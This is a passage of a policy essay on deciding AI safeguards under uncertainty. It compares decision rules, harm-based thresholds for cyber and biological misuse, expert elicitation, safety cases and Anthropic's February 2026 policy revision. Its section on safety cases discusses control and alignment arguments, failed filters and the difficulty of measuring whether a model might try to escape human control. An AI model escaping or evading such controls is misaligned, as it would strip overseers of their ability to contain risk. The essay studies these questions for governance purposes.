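Now suppose that weak elicitation makes the test catch only 80% of dangerous models instead of 90%. Twenty dangerous models pass instead of ten, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 3.1%. The developer should then add the safeguards even though the model passed. The decision changes when the detection rate falls below about 87%, but developers can't measure the rate that precisely because they have hardly any known dangerous models to test.

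The best argument for this rule is that it accounts for the harm from both mistakes. The main objection is that it needs values for *p* and *L*, which are hard to estimate. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist could give you a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein doubts that anyone has better grounds for a probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

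Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the probability of danger then depends on how the possibilities are divided. Listing them as "safe" and "dangerous" gives a 50% chance of danger, but splitting "dangerous" into "dangerous in biology" and "dangerous in cybersecurity" raises it to 67% without any new evidence.

Often, though, a rough range is enough. If experts agree only that the chance of danger is between 5% and 40%, and the cut-off is 2%, the decision is clear because the whole range is above the cut-off. Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning breakeven analysis, and thinks complete ignorance about probabilities is "pretty rare" in regulation. The expected-cost rule gives no answer when the range includes the cut-off, as a range of 0.5% to 10% would.

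### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties deal with such cases through the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes an example of each. Under the weak form, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. It appears in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998.

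Sunstein considers the weak form of the precautionary principle a truism, but a useful one when a company demands proof of harm before it will accept any rules. However, it doesn't specify how much precaution to take. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls.

Versions of the principle also differ in what they require. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, distinguishes among a duty to keep a margin of safety, a duty to use the best available technology, and an outright ban. A developer that adds filters because it is unsure whether a capability is dangerous is following something like the technology version, and one that stops work is following something like the ban.

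A good argument for the strong form is that the developer knows the most about its model and is best placed to produce the missing evidence. If doubt counted in the developer's favor, it would have little reason to look for that evidence.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones, and some people die waiting. In cybersecurity, releasing a model that finds software flaws may help criminals, while withholding it may leave hospitals with flaws they could have repaired. A rule against creating any serious risk prohibits both choices. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they ignore some of the risks.

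This objection is strong against a principle that covers every possible harm but weaker against one that covers only catastrophes, because the risks on the two sides are then seldom equal. If releasing a model might contribute to a pandemic and restricting it would slow some research by a few months, few people would feel paralyzed. But they would decide by comparing the sizes of the harms, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

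### Maximin

Maximin is a more exact version of the same cautious approach. The decision maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, the worst outcome is a loss of 20 with safeguards and a loss of 1,000 without them. A decision maker who follows maximin therefore chooses safeguards, whether the chance of danger is one in ten or one in a billion.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when a decision maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

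Sunstein replies that the rule then risks being trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. In the disputed cases, they would have to give up a great deal, so the condition about gains isn't met. He argues that eliminating the worst that AI could do would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive in a few situations, including some where nobody can assign probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, also finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

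Rawls's conditions fit the narrow weapons filters on Claude Opus 4 well, because nearly all users lost nothing they cared about. The conditions fit Fable 5's original filter much less well, because it covered almost all of biology.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage thought maximin was too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed minimax regret instead. Regret is the gap between the result someone gets and the best result they could have had if they had known the truth. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

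The two rules can lead to different choices when a developer has more than two options. Suppose the model is worth 300 to its users and developer, and the safeguards prevent only 600 of the 1,000 loss. The developer can also keep the model to itself.

| Option | Result if the model is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Largest regret | Average if the chance of danger is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
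| Release with baseline protection | 300 | −700 | 700 | 200 |
| Release with extra safeguards | 280 | −120 | 120 | 240 |
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

Under maximin, the best choice is to hold the model back, since nothing can then go wrong. Minimax regret favors releasing it with safeguards, because holding back a safe model would forgo a benefit of 300. The expected-cost rule also favors release with safeguards here, and would for any chance of danger between about 3% and 70%.

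Minimax regret is attractive because it counts lost benefits against a decision without needing probabilities. It can still support strong action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to compare climate policies under 100 models of the climate and economy, and finds that guarding against errors in the models favors faster cuts in CO2 emissions.

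A well-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option it recommends. Suppose the developer could instead sell its model only to a government's cyber defense agency. The deal would bring in 200 if the model is powerful enough to be dangerous and lose 50 if it isn't. The best result with a dangerous model is now 200 instead of 0, so the largest regret from releasing with safeguards rises from 120 to 320. The largest regret from holding the model back is still 300, and the largest regret from the new deal is 350. Minimax regret now favors holding the model back over releasing it with safeguards, even though the developer would turn down the new deal.

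### Robust decision making

Robust decision making means looking for a choice that does reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of trying to find the best choice. Robert Lempert, a researcher at the think tank RAND, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) that the method is meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) examines a similar problem, in which the danger threshold is unknown. It simulates a community that benefits from polluting a lake. Above some unknown level, the pollution triggers a change in the water that may be irreversible. Lempert and Collins compared minimizing expected cost, following the precautionary principle, and three robust approaches. The robust approaches were accepting a slightly worse result to rely less on assumptions,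 aiming for an acceptable result in as many futures as possible, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that such strategies may be better than the calculated optimum when uncertainty is deep and there are many options.

If experts in the original AI example put the chance of danger anywhere from 1% to 30%, going without safeguards has an expected cost of between 10 and 300. The safeguards cost 20 in every case. The developer overspends by at most 10 if it adds them, but it could lose 280 more than necessary if it doesn't. People who disagree strongly about the probability can still agree to add the safeguards.

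The main objection is that the answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) makes this point about decision rules in general. The analyst may exclude futures that nobody knows enough to rule out, or include ones that the available evidence does rule out. For example, light safeguards may look robust only because the analyst left out futures with expert attackers.

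Dominitz and Manski also stress that no rule is best in every situation. Researchers broadly agree only that a decision maker should discard any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better, such as a filter that blocks more legitimate work than another filter without stopping more attacks.

Developers can often act without choosing between the rules. For example, when safeguards cost 20 and reliably prevent a loss of 1,000, the expected-cost rule (at a 10% chance of danger), maximin, minimax regret and robust decision making all favor using them. The rules start to give different answers when safeguards are expensive or unreliable, or when the choice is whether to release the model at all.

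### When is another test worth running?

A test is worth something only if its result could change what the developer does. In the original example, without a test, the developer would add safeguards at a cost of 20. With a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, it would add them only when the test flags a model. That happens 36% of the time, so the safeguards would cost 7.2 on average. The developer would also bear an expected loss of 10 from dangerous models that pass. The total is 17.2, so the test saves 2.8. If the test costs 5, the developer should skip it and add the safeguards.

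A perfect test would save 18, but a test that catches only 80% of dangerous models would save nothing, because the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result.

Doctors face the same choice when they suspect a disease. Pauker and Kassirer derived two cut-offs for the probability of disease in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Below the lower cut-off, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only when the probability is between the two.

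For the invented AI test, assuming it is free, these cut-offs are about 0.7% and 12.5%. A model that starts below 0.7% would stay under the 2% line even after a flag, and one that starts above 12.5% would stay over it even after a pass. Weak elicitation lowers the upper cut-off to about 6.7%, which is why the test becomes useless for a model that starts at 10%. The more suspicious a model looks before the test, the better the test has to be for a pass to clear it.

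Testing also has drawbacks besides its cost. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden on the developer, taking into account the developer's size and whether it created its own constraints. A large company that is short of time because it announced an early launch date would therefore have a weak reason for skipping a test.

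Waiting for better evidence is sometimes sensible. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori) extends the cost-loss model to people who can act on today's forecast or wait for a later one that will probably be more accurate. The later forecast is about the same weather, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before a long trial ends. Sunstein also points out that officials who lack the information to make a decision usually lack the information to work out what would be lost by waiting.

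### Acting first and testing later

A developer can avoid much of the loss from delay if it adds safeguards at once and removes them if a later test shows it doesn't need them. Suppose the cost of 20 and the loss of 1,000 both build up evenly over a year, and a perfect test takes three months. The model again has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the table leaves out the price of the test.

| What the developer does | Expected cost over the year |
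|---|---|
| Releases the model without safeguards while it tests | 26.5 |
| Releases it with safeguards while it tests | 6.5 |
| Keeps the safeguards all year and never tests | 20 |
| Holds the model back while it tests | 1.5, plus three months of lost benefits |

Releasing the model with safeguards and then testing it usually has the lowest expected loss. Three months of safeguards add a loss of 5, and a 10% chance of needing them for the other nine months adds 1.5. Releasing the model without safeguards first would expose people to an expected loss of 25 during those three months. Holding the model back has a lower expected loss only if the lost benefits are below 5.

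This argument assumes that the developer can remove the safeguards with little loss. If the developer incurred the whole 20 at the start, a later test would save nothing. The argument also assumes that someone runs the test and acts on the result. No developer did so in the cases described earlier, so the saving has been mostly theoretical.

Open-weight models need testing before release, because nobody can recall the copies. If a test shows three months after release that a model is dangerous, people who downloaded it can keep using it for years. The reversible choice is to keep the files private until the tests are done, perhaps while letting people use the model through the company's own servers.

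Restrictions can do irreversible harm too. If a filter delays a new treatment by six months, loosening it later doesn't help the patients who died in the meantime. A defender whose model refuses to help during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face, can't go back and respond with one that helps. Such losses belong in *c*, and they can change whether safeguards are justified. If *c* were 200 instead of 20, the cut-off would be 20%, and a 10% chance of danger would no longer justify the safeguards, though a flag that raised the chance to 25% would. A developer that counts only its own expenses will therefore set the cut-off too low and call a restriction reversible when it isn't for everyone.

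### What "cannot rule out" implies

When a developer adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it is following the strong precautionary principle, which treats a model as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't. If the developer means the phrase literally, the rule works like maximin, because any chance of danger above zero triggers the same safeguards. The main advantage of this approach, as with drug regulators' margins, is that an inconclusive test leads to more caution.

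The objection is that almost no danger can be ruled out completely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that evaluations can't give total confidence in a model's safety, because nobody can anticipate every way an AI system could cause harm.

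More testing can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Just as a small group of healthy rats can't prove a dose harmless, 300 failed attempts at a task are still consistent with a true success rate of about 1%. More failures would lower that figure but never to zero, and it covers only the task tested. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to every model ever released, including GPT-2, and wouldn't help anyone decide which models need stronger safeguards.

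In 2002 a European Union court faced the same problem when it upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed that might have made bacteria resistant to treatment. According to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, the judges held that officials did not need conclusive evidence of the danger but could not act on "mere conjecture". Officials first had to assess how likely and how serious the harm was. This standard and Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic both exclude far-fetched dangers, but people can still disagree about whether a particular concern meets them.

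A developer can make the phrase more useful by adding a number. In the invented example, "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" would become "we cannot show that the chance of danger is below 2%". The developer would still have to produce the evidence, and a poor test would still count against release, but some models could pass. Outsiders could also ask how the developer chose 2% and whether it had considered the losses to patients and defenders. The cut-off would be much lower for a capability that could kill millions of people than for one that could take a few websites offline.

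## Can the line be set by estimated harm?

A cut-off such as 2% depends on how much damage a dangerous model could do, which most capability thresholds describe only vaguely. Some researchers want to include the damage in the threshold. Suppose again that a model raises would-be attackers' chance of success from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. If 50 people try each year and each success kills 2,000 people, the model adds 50 × 0.01 × 2,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. People would then have to decide whether 1,000 expected deaths a year are too many, rather than whether doubling the chance of success is "significant" help.

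*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit based on estimated harm a risk threshold. It sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be, whatever abilities cause it. Such limits are common in other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. For nuclear plants, British regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

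### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimum standards. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The harm that AI adds is the estimated harm with AI minus the estimated harm without it, summed over all types of attack. AI can raise the total by increasing the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often attacks succeed or how much damage each success does.

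Anterola and colleagues start from an external estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten types of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to sabotage by states. For one type, ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, which comes to $100 billion a year.

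They then suppose that anyone can use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume that it leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 trials. But Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same success rate another way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. That gives 8.4%, and a very different answer:

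5,000 × 0.084 × $4 million = $1.68 billion a year

Changing one input, the attackers' success rate, cuts the estimate to a seventh, and neither value for that rate is reliable. One comes from a simulation that does not directly measure how often real crimes succeed, and the other comes from stage-by-stage figures in a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. An 8.4% success rate is also far below the 50% assumed for criminals without AI, which makes sense only if the new attackers are much less skilled.

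The estimate could also be too low, because the $12 billion includes only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

Across all ten types of attack, the estimate for public access is $67.9 billion a year. Using 8.4% for the two types that rely on the simulation lowers it only to about $52 billion, because almost three quarters of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. That share is an assumption, since Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type to add up to $500 billion.

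### The same model, released differently

Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimated harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, as a free download | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
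| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The estimate for public access is far above that, even at the low end of its range. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to bring the estimate below $1 billion. An auditor could investigate whether they do, for example by measuring how many criminals pass the identity checks and how often users get around the filters.

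But the exposure factors are guesses. If vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as Anterola and colleagues assume, the estimated harm from giving vetted users access would also exceed $1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. California's figure refers to damage from a single incident, whereas theirs is the total for a year of mostly small crimes. If a million people each lost $1,000 to fraud, the total would reach $1 billion, but most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe. Many regulators in other industries avoid this problem by setting separate limits for events that kill many people at once.

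The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. But even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the less skilled attacks, about $18 billion in harm would remain. So the case against unrestricted public access is fairly robust within this model, although the exact figures are not.

### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues base their minimum cybersecurity threshold on a model's success rate on the 32-step attack, not on dollars. They propose that a developer add safeguards once that rate is distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of trials and the software around the model in advance. They would also limit each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, because models do better with more tokens.

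Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten trials in this test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than both, but its result triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. A common minimum threshold would have required both companies to act. This example supports shared thresholds more strongly than any of the dollar figures do.

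The statistical rule needs work. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky trial doesn't decide the matter. But a single success always puts it above zero, since a model that cannot complete the attack would never succeed. Missing a capable model is the more serious error. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials, but only about a 4% chance of failing all thirty if thirty are run.

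Newer models probably far exceed this minimum. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without human help, but they don't specify the scores that would trigger them. OpenAI's difficult decision about Astra concerned hardened targets, so the minimum would not have helped OpenAI make it.

### A speed limit for AI research

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate harm from automated AI research, because such research has no single path to harm and no precedent. Instead, they look for a rule that fits what all three companies have already accepted. A model would cross their threshold if it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

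They derive this from the companies' own wording. Three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months of normal progress, a gain of one year. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal speed for a year, which also gains one year.

They tested the rule with Anthropic's combined benchmark score. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 a year, so the model was below the threshold.

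The two thresholds match only in the special case that Anterola and colleagues chose. A company that made four years' worth of normal progress every year would never cross their threshold. Companies could easily agree on it as a minimum, but it is too weak to give much warning.

### Biology without a track record

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Because the formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, excellent advice on planning adds little to the overall chance of success if a later stage remains almost impossible.

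An attacker is more likely to get through a stage if there are several routes through it. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An estimate based on only one route will be too low.

Anterola and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against reports of real break-ins, but they have little to check estimates of biological attacks against, because hardly anyone has attempted a sophisticated one in modern times. No single existing test covers every stage leading to an attack, can still distinguish between the best models, and is widely accepted. No one has published expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage.

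They do describe the threshold they would set if they had those estimates. Experts would judge how much AI improves an attacker's chances at the physical and hands-on stages, and a computer would combine their answers in many simulations. A model would cross the threshold if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, it multiplied the attacker's chance of success by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two. This rule is more cautious than one based on the average.

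In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti considers AI that enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. Righetti estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

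Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of about $8 million per life. Readers can dispute either number, which they could not do if Righetti had only called the risk "significant". Eleven reviewers gave similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty.

### How experts' guesses become an estimate

Where there are no records, researchers ask experts for estimates. The usual approach is the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the method's principles are repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion. In the version that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts, experts make estimates alone, discuss them and then estimate again. The researchers then combine the second set of estimates.

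Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this method to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of these estimates because the study covered several levels of AI ability.

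To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and calculated the total damage. The totals varied widely, which shows how much the experts disagree.

The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the chance of success. One expert seems to have overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate that was a third of that figure. The average increase in damage was above the range that contained the middle half of the results, because a minority of very high values raised it. For example, if eight experts estimate a loss of $1 billion and a ninth estimates $100 billion, the average is $12 billion, mostly because of the ninth expert.

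Human panels are slow, so Murray and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five kinds of cybersecurity expert. They relied on these simulated experts for the other eight scenarios in their study. Where they could compare the two groups, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That warning also applies to the 8.4% success rate, which Anterola and colleagues derived from this work.

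Experts disagree even more about biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people how likely it was that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that is 5 to 1,000 expected deaths. A regulator that set a limit of 100 expected deaths could therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on which of these people it asked.

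Specialist knowledge did not make people better at predicting the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. This was only one trial, but it is a reason to include good forecasters on a panel as well as specialists.

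Estimates can also shift for no obvious reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported an earlier survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a similar epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it within months. Yet the median in the later survey by Parry and colleagues was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different questions, but a regulator that had relied on the first would have expected a risk five times as high as the second survey's median.

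After learning the trial's results, the forecasters in the later survey lowered their median to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

### Acting at "substantial" risk

Because these estimates are so uncertain, a developer that waits for clear evidence of severe risk may act too late. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend setting the limit at roughly "substantial" risk, which leaves a margin before "severe". By "substantial" they mean more than detectable. A small but measurable increase in a model's abilities should lead to closer study but not count as intolerable, because otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. For models that people can download, they suggest a limit as low as halfway to the level of human experts.

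They also advise researchers to collect a larger sample when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. That works for a trial with too few participants. It helps much less with expert estimates, because asking 900 experts instead of nine would measure the average expert opinion more precisely but not show whether it is right.

Raman and colleagues also warn against relying only on formal risk calculations, which can draw attention to the dangers that are easiest to quantify. There is plenty of data on losses from cybercrime but almost none on losses from biological attacks, so a developer who relied only on these calculations could neglect the danger that might kill the most people.

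### What numbers add

Even so, using estimated harm solves some problems that capability thresholds do not. OpenAI and Anthropic set their weapons thresholds at very different levels of harm, but expressing both in expected deaths would make them comparable. The same measure could cover cyberattacks, so that a developer would not spend heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one. Whoever sets the limit would also have to say openly how much harm is acceptable.

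Regulators would gain a practical tool. They could set the limit and let companies find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

However, a company could meet the limit by producing a low estimate, which would be hard to disprove with so little data. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder to manipulate the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

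Even when people use numerical estimates of harm, they can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that limits on the annual probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

False precision may be the greatest danger in using harm estimates. A figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and readers may forget that it depends on guesses about exposure and attack volume. A developer should publish the range of estimates and show which inputs change the conclusion.

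### Using harm to place a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimated harm should inform capability thresholds without replacing them. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that risk, and treat that estimate as one consideration when setting the capability threshold. The developer would mainly test a new model's abilities, which is easier than estimating its harm from scratch. Risk estimates could play a larger part if they improve.

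Suppose a regulator will let AI add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.85 percentage points when it enables an extra 10% of graduates to make a dangerous virus. If the risk rises in proportion to the share of graduates, the capability threshold would be an extra 1.2% of graduates.

No laboratory trial of ordinary size could detect such a small change. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a trial would need almost 6,000 people in each group, according to the standard sample-size formula. Righetti's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it cannot establish that 1.2% is the right threshold. But even if the true threshold were several times higher, a trial with about 75 people per group would be too small to show that a model falls below it.

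## Who decides borderline cases, and who must prove what?

When a trial is too small to show which side of a threshold a model is on, the verdict depends on who has to prove what. In the invented trial with 40 people per group, the measured uplift was 2, the interval ran from 0.97 to 4.1, and the danger line was 3. Because the interval includes 3, the trial did not show whether the true uplift was above or below the line. The developer can therefore release the model with ordinary safeguards if models count as safe until someone shows that they are dangerous, but needs stronger safeguards if models count as dangerous until someone shows that they are safe.

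Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove something, from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence has to be. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 40% chance of being over a threshold, and that whoever carries the burden must be 95% sure. Neither critics trying to show danger nor a developer trying to show safety could meet that standard, so the model passes if the burden is on the critics and doesn't pass if it is on the developer. If the standard were only "more likely than not", the model would pass whoever carried the burden, because it is 60% likely to be under the threshold. The burden matters most when the standard is high, as it usually is for catastrophic risks.

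### Safety cases

A developer that carries the burden of proof can try to meet it with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that developers typically rely on: the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

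The developer of a borderline model cannot show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so it needs a different safety argument. OpenAI justified releasing Astra mainly with a control argument, which relied on refusals, filters and limited access. An alignment argument helps little against misuse, because the harmful intent comes from the human attacker.

A control argument for a model with extensive knowledge of biology might start from the claim that novices can't use it to make a weapon. The developer would support this with smaller claims that the filters catch dangerous questions, that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying, and that thieves can't get the model's files. Each needs its own evidence, so a critic can see exactly which claim to challenge. For example, Anthropic discovered that its weapons filters had not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months,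 and a fact like that undermines the claim about filters.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that failed to deal with the hazard, and an outside adviser had endorsed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

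Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 had a milder form of this problem. METR agreed with the report's verdict on automated research, but said it would probably have rejected that verdict on Anthropic's evidence alone, which is all that someone with only the report would have had to check it against.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can properly audit such arguments yet. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that someone could verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence itself, because researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on private judgments.

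### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability level, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic described the lower sets in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

Anthropic replaced this scheme in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For help with known weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced for Claude Opus 4. For automated AI research, it recommends that every leading developer be able to defend its models against theft by top-tier states, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

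Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals rather than hard commitments, and publicly grades itself against them. Its Risk Reports explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to each other, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Some promises depend on what competitors do. In Anthropic's current policy, these promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

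| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will (clear evidence) | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument (strong evidence) | Match or beat the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
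| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost (strong evidence) | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if a competitor is close behind and has poor or unknown safeguards, which is also when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

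Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Unclear test results had weakened its public argument, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels on its own. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the requirements for the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

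The first reason concerns the burden of proof. For its own models, Anthropic accepted that doubt was enough to require safeguards. But when it asked governments and other companies to act too, it had to show that the danger was real, and results in its "zone of ambiguity" could not show that. A shared rule that models are dangerous until shown safe would have removed the problem, but none existed.

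### Who benefits from doubt now?

Critics say that ambiguity used to oblige Anthropic to be careful but now gives it more discretion. The wording of its policies supports this criticism. From October 2024, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model. Under the current policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research "if we determine" that it meets the conditions, so an unclear result counts in the model's favor.

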